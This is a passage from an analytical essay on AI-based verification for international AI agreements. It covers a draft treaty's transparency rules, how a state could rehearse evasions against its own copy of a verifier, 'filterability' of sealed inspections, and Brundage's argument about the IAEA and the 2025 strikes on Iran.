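A country can interview a human inspector and reject her, but it cannot check where her loyalties lie. With an AI verifier, the United States and China could each inspect the code, test it themselves and confirm that the version in use was the one they had approved. They could also demand equal access to its evidence. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues requires its technical body to give both governments everything it receives, unfiltered, which would make it hard for either to suspect the staff of hiding something for the other.

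Examination has a cost, because a state that holds a copy of the verifier can practise against it. If the software catches 99% of disguises and Norland tries 500 different ones on its own copy, it has a good chance of finding one that works:

1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 99.3%

Norland could never rehearse like this against a human inspector. The treaty body could keep some of the software secret or change it often, but then rivals could not fully examine it and its test record would count for less. Joint work on verification may also reveal other secrets. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) warns that inspectors in data centres could learn about a rival's hardware and its vulnerabilities.

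AI's advantage in secrecy seems more promising. Norland could let software examine its records on a sealed computer inside the country, report only "within the limit" or "over the limit", and then erase everything else, whereas a human inspector cannot erase the memory of a building's layout. If the method worked, it would ease the fear of spying that has blocked many inspections.

Daley calls this requirement filterability. Inspectors should learn whether a state is complying without learning its other secrets, and the state should be able to check what they collected, kept and disclosed. He considers filterability unproven against a hostile state. Data that looks harmless also becomes more revealing as software improves. A series of simple reports on chip use might show how often a laboratory runs experiments, and a rival could store the reports and analyse them with a stronger model years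 later.

A short answer is also hard to challenge. If the sealed computer reports "over the limit" and Norland denies it, other governments will want to see the evidence, but showing it would expose the secrets the method was meant to protect. The arrangement therefore works better for routine reassurance than for accusations, and would be a poor basis for automatic penalties.

### Credible findings and the strikes on Iran

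In an essay written during strikes on Iran, Brundage argues that an IAEA for AI would need access to the places that matter and credibility with almost everyone. He says "bombs are still falling" even though the real IAEA largely had both and nobody really doubted its main conclusions about Iran.

He somewhat overstates the agreement. Iran rejects the Agency's claim to be impartial, and he himself notes that the United States and Israel apparently disagreed about whether Iran had decided to build a weapon. But his main point stands. Inspectors had measured Iran's uranium, and the Board had made its finding, before Israel attacked in June 2025. More accurate measurements would not have settled whether the governments concerned should negotiate, impose sanctions or bomb.

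Brundage still supports an IAEA for AI. He thinks common safety standards could ease some of the pressure on competing countries, and he expects the supply of advanced chips to be easier to monitor than nuclear technology. He also suggests that credible "AI auditors" might help with details that human inspectors struggle to see, though he thinks nobody yet knows how much they could help.

If the problem in Iran is that governments respond to findings late, selectively or by military force, letting an AI enforcer respond instead might solve only part of it. Penalties might become faster and more consistent for countries that accepted them. But the United States and Israel did not need the IAEA's permission to attack, and they would not have needed an AI enforcer's permission either. To restrain them, the enforcer would need a power that no inspectorate has ever had over the strongest states.
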